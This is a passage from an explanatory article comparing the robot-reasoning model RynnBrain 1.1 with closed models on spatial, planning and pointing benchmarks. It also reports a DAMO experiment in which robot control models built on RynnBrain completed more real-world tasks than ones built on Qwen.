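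| ERQA | 46.5 | 47.5 | 75.8 | 72.3 | 61.5 |
| EgoPlan-Bench2 | 37.0 | 42.6 | 69.3 | 53.1 | 48.4 |
| RefSpatial-Bench | 63.2 | 52.8 | 78.0 | 76.4 | 56.3 |
| Average of all 28 tests | 63.1 | 62.3 | 73.3 | 73.0 | 67.9 |

RynnBrain 1.1-9B still leads on measuring rooms and on piecing scenes together from a few photographs. It is far behind GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.6 Flash on mixed reasoning about robot scenes and on choosing the next step. It also no longer has the lead in pointing that RynnBrain had in February over general models such as GPT-5.2. The closed models would probably score even higher with more thinking. RynnBrain's remaining advantages over them are that a 9B model can run on the robot's own computer and that its owner can train it further.

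None of these evaluations includes scores for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 or ER 2, so they can't show how far Google has since fixed ER 1.5's weakness in pointing.

The strongest evidence that RynnBrain's training is useful comes from tests on robots. DAMO trained two VLAs on the same demonstrations with the same settings, one starting from RynnBrain 1.1 and the other from a Qwen model. Each VLA attempted three tasks, sprinkling petals, pouring wine and picking up spatulas, 20 times per task. The RynnBrain version completed 52 of the 60 attempts and the Qwen version completed 36, a difference too large to attribute to chance. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, another robot control model, completed 44. Li and colleagues didn't train a version starting from Cosmos-Reason2, although its open weights would have allowed it.
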